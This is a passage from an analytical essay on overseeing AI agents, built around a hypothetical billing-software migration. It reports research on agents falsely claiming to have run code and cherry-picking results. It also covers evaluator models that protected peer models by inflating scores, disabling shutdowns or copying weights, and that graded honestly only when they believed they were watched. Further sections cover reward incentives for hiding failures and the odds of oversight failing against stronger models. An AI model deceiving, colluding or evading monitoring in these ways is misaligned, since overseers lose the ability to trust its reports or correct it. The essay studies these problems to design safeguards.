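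Distinguishing deception from disobedience also helps, because an agent can exceed its instructions and say so openly, or stay within them and misdescribe the result. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, places incidents on separate scales for how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond what the user intended.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) includes an example of the second kind, in which Qwen3.6-27B claimed to have run code that it had not run and repeated the claim when the user asked about it. The paper also cites earlier reports of models misdescribing their work, including a 2025 investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. Asking the agent what it did is therefore a weak check, and it can fail even without deception, because models can be sincerely wrong about their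 own actions.

Some misleading reports contain no false statements. Suppose an agent tries a worthless method 20 times, and each trial has a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. There is a 64% chance that at least one trial will look successful, and a report that mentions only that trial will be accurate. An evaluator can spot the problem only by seeing all 20 trials.

Anthropic had seen Claude cherry-pick results in this way, so it checked for cheating when it had Claude agents do alignment research. The agents proposed training methods, tested them on public benchmarks and tried to improve the scores. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed about 1,600 of their transcripts and found attempts to cheat in 39, or 2.4%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's attempts still tend to show in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true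 of future models. The 2.4% figure covers several kinds of cheating, so it does not show how often agents overstate their success. No published study seems to have measured how often they do so in runs as long as the billing migration.

### Evaluators that protect the agent they judge

An evaluator may read an accurate record and still report too favourably. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) studied eight models in a role where doing the job properly would lead to another model being shut down. In one scenario, the evaluating model scored 20 of the other model's answers against a benchmark. The researchers had made the answers bad enough to fail, which would lead to the other model's shutdown.

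All eight models protected the model they were evaluating in some way, without being told to and knowing only about their past dealings with it. They introduced errors into their reports, disabled the other model's shutdown, or copied its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server. They did this more often for models that had cooperated with them, but also for some that had not.

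In *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Kahn (2026) reports for *Fortune* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a friendly model in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied another model's weights in up to 97%. An evaluator that only reads segments can do neither. Two other findings are more relevant to the billing company: models inflated scores, and some graded accurately when they believed people were watching and less accurately when they did not. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly instead, which leaves a segment unreviewed but lets the supervisor know about it.

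A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models, with 50 trials for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. It confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios but not its size. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the originals, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The replication also replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Four models protected the employee about as much as they had protected an AI. This suggests that the models were reluctant to seriously harm whoever they were judging, rather than loyal to other AI systems.

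If that is right, the staged threat matters a great deal. A billing evaluator that reports a disabled test does not condemn the task agent, and the company can avoid implying that it does. It can leave out the task agent's name and history, say nothing about what happens after a bad verdict, and ask for facts in a ledger before a score. But an evaluator with access to company files might still work out the consequences for itself, as the models in the experiments did. Kahn also mentions Google DeepMind research that attributed earlier results on models resisting their own shutdown largely to prompts that stressed the importance of the goal. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley study, replied that her team's prompts contained no such language.

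Even moderate favouritism could undo much of the benefit of using several evaluators. Suppose the five evaluators in the earlier example, who each caught 40% of faults, now stay silent about half the faults they notice. If they choose independently which faults to report, the chance that at least one objects to a fault falls from 92% to 67%, and the chance that at least two object falls from 66% to 26%. A rule that requires two objections therefore loses more than a rule that requires one. If all five stay silent about the same half, even the one-objection rule catches only 46% of faults.

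### When the verdict becomes a reward

Training on the evaluators' verdicts can produce misleading reports without any plan on the agent's part. Suppose the agent cannot fix the tax test. It receives a reward of 0 if it admits this and 1 if the evaluators believe that the module works. Let m be the chance that they miss the disabled test, and let k be the penalty when they find it. Hiding the failure then earns, on average,

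m − (1 − m)k.

If the evaluators miss 30% of disabled tests and there is no penalty for being caught, hiding the failure earns 0.3 on average and admitting it earns nothing. Training will tend to strengthen whichever behavior earns more. If m is the miss rate, admitting the failure earns more when the penalty is above m / (1 − m), which is about 0.43 here. The penalty would have to exceed 9 for a fault that evaluators miss 90% of the time, and no penalty is large enough for a fault they always miss.

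Large penalties also hurt honest agents. If evaluators wrongly accuse 5% of good work and the penalty is 9, an agent that does everything properly earns an average of 0.5 instead of 1. Improving detection is safer than raising the penalty, but it has to cover the faults that the agent actually learns to produce.

Optimising against a fixed measure doesn't always go wrong. The methods that Anthropic's research agents developed also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen, on the auditing tool Petri and on larger models. Those agents were searching for methods rather than being trained on the scores, so the optimisation pressure was somewhat different. But a company could run a similar test by keeping one group of evaluators out of training and comparing their verdicts with those of the group that supplies the reward. If approval rose from 60% to 90% in the training group but only from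 60% to 65% in the other, most of the improvement would come from pleasing the training evaluators in particular. The comparison wouldn't detect problems that both groups overlook.

The same caution applies to the agent's written reasoning, which evaluators read for signs of cheating. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, the signs may disappear while the cheating continues. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists the disclosure that Anthropic had exposed models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

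### What a gap in ability does to oversight

A task agent with something to hide is harder to oversee if it is also more capable than its evaluators. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues treat oversight as a game between the two sides. Each model receives two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as the opponent trying to defeat oversight. They use the Elo system from chess, in which an overseer with rating E_G beats an opponent with rating E_H with probability

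p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

If the overseer and its opponent have equal ratings, each has a 50% chance of winning. If the opponent is rated 400 points higher in the game, the overseer wins about 9% of the time.

The two ratings are separate because general ability may help one side more than the other. Engels and colleagues measure general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In their model, skill at a game is flat until a player is able enough to play at all, rises in a straight line, and levels off when extra ability no longer helps. They fitted such lines to four games and estimated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability:

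| Game | The overseer's job | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden opponent in a group discussion | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a short program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

Debate looks much the best, but a judge who guesses is right half the time, so 51.7% is hardly better than chance.

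These estimates already assume the best use of *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step. Smaller steps are each more likely to succeed, but more of them are needed.

For example, suppose the gap is 800 points, general ability helps both sides equally, and the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent. A single step across the whole gap succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 400 points each succeed 50% of the time, so both succeed 25% of the time. Four steps give the best result, 33%, and eight give 27%. If the game favours the opponent at equal ability, one step is best.

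The result would apply if the billing company used an old, trusted model to approve a newer evaluator, then relied on that evaluator to approve a still newer one. Each approval would add a chance of failure that later steps might not correct. The company's layers of summaries don't work this way, because a summariser doesn't certify that the next model up is trustworthy.

The games also show that greater ability does not always favour the side with something to hide. In Debate and Wargames, stronger models were better overseers but hardly better opponents. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often as opponents, mainly because more of their backdoors worked as intended. Working backdoors from stronger models were no harder to spot than those from weaker ones.

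The percentages are rough guides at best, because the researchers told models to act as opponents, the games were short, and the calculation treats the steps as independent. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are far behind current ones. The practical lesson is to give evaluators jobs in which checking is much easier than deceiving, such as comparing invoice totals with those from the old software.

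### Protected logs, outside evaluators and planted faults

The billing agent writes much of the record that evaluators read, so the company needs another source for at least part of it. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, recommends treating everything an agent outputs, including its reasoning, as untrusted input. The systems that record and display its work should have the same protection as other security-critical software.

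If separate software records every command and its result in a log that the agent has no permission to change, a program can compare the agent's claims with that log. For example, if the final report says that the full set of tests passed, the log should contain a run that included the tax test. This check catches false claims about recorded events, but not a poor explanation of a real event or a result that the agent selected from many. Detecting such selection requires a log of the whole run, including abandoned attempts.

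Using evaluators from different developers is a limited safeguard. It keeps a model from judging a copy of itself, and it may prevent one company's training mistakes from affecting every evaluator. But Potter and colleagues found protective behaviour in models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers, so a mixed ensemble could share the tendency, just as models from different companies can make the same honest errors.

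The company can measure how often evaluators fail to report faults by planting some itself. If the evaluators report all of 30 planted faults, it can be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than 10% of faults of that kind. To test for favouritism, it could prepare two versions of each case and add to one a statement that a bad verdict will end the agent's use. If evaluators reported the fault in 80 of 100 cases without the statement but only 60 of 100 with it, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance.

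Planted cases give little evidence about kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant. They also lose their value if evaluators recognise them. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe, and may understand more about how people monitor them. An evaluator that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass and still mislead the supervisor. The best planted cases are probably real faults from earlier projects, inserted into ordinary segments.

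### Observers with access to the agent's internal state

Evaluators that read a transcript see only what the agent wrote and did. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, published in November 2026, describes an observer that can also access the computation behind the agent's answers. The observer is another role in the same model, so it shares the agent's weights and internal activity. It answers questions about the agent, and the agent does not see these questions or the answers.

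The researchers first trained the observer to predict what the agent would do with a request and to explain answers influenced by a hidden instruction, such as one to talk like a pirate. They then rewarded the observer for reasoning its way to correct predictions, including predictions of how the agent would respond if the request changed slightly. They checked each prediction against the agent's actual behaviour, so the observer received no reward for one that was plausible but wrong.

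They compared methods by AUROC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The averages below are for transcripts from the original Qwen3.6-27B, with each method answering immediately:

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Training the agent to be honest, then asking it | 0.864 |
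| A more capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| A decoder of the model's internal activity | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained agent | 0.776 |

The observer therefore ranked about 9% of pairs wrongly, compared with 17% for the outside model. Access to the agent's computation seems to matter, because two larger models trained on the same data without that access reached only 0.684 and 0.647.

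The advantage disappeared when both methods reasoned before giving a probability: the observer scored 0.823 and the outside monitor, GLM-5.3, scored 0.822. The researchers suspect that a stated probability is too coarse a measure, which could explain why the observer did worse with reasoning than without. The gains were also uneven, and were largest for detecting when the agent changed an ethical judgment to please the user or when its values influenced an estimate on an unrelated subject. On false claims of having run code or of being human, the observer did about as well as the best alternative. The billing company would care most about false claims of work done, so it might gain little.

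These results all come from one fairly small model, and one of the tests had only 40 cases. None of the tests involved a model trained to pursue a hidden goal. The observer also shares its weights with the agent it reports on, so whatever makes the agent misleading could affect the observer too. The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the agent, which might learn to evade the observer. For now, an observer looks useful as a second source of evidence alongside the outside evaluators.

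### Whether these safeguards are enough

The case for relying on checks is that a misleading agent has to get past all of them, while the supervisor needs only one clue. If each misleading step has a 20% chance of discovery and the agent takes 20 of them, it goes undetected only about 1% of the time, if the chances are independent. Recent experience supports this. Rein observes that agents in several serious incidents left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and logs, and that current models still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. In one case at OpenAI, an agent contacted an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began a review three minutes later.

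The same case shows a limit, because the run continued for another two and a half hours, during which an agent could send many wrong invoices. If the agent needs only one harmful step, it has an 80% chance of success when the chance of discovery is 20%. The chances of discovery at different checks may also not be independent, since an agent that understands how the company monitors it could avoid them all.

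The more serious objection is that the good record may depend on what agents cannot yet do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment is low because the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities or severe hidden misalignment, and safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent much of the harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

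The reviewers thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted its methods would reveal a higher risk if one arose. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report, so they did not test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, but METR says Anthropic removed nothing and no conclusions changed.

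On this evidence, the safeguards are probably adequate for the billing migration while the company can still reject the code, but much less adequate for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending invoices or deleting customer records. For those actions, the company should not rely on someone noticing a misleading report in time. It can withhold the permissions the agent would need and have a person do these tasks after checking the data directly. The safeguards will also need new tests with each more capable agent, because they may have worked on the previous one only because of its limits.
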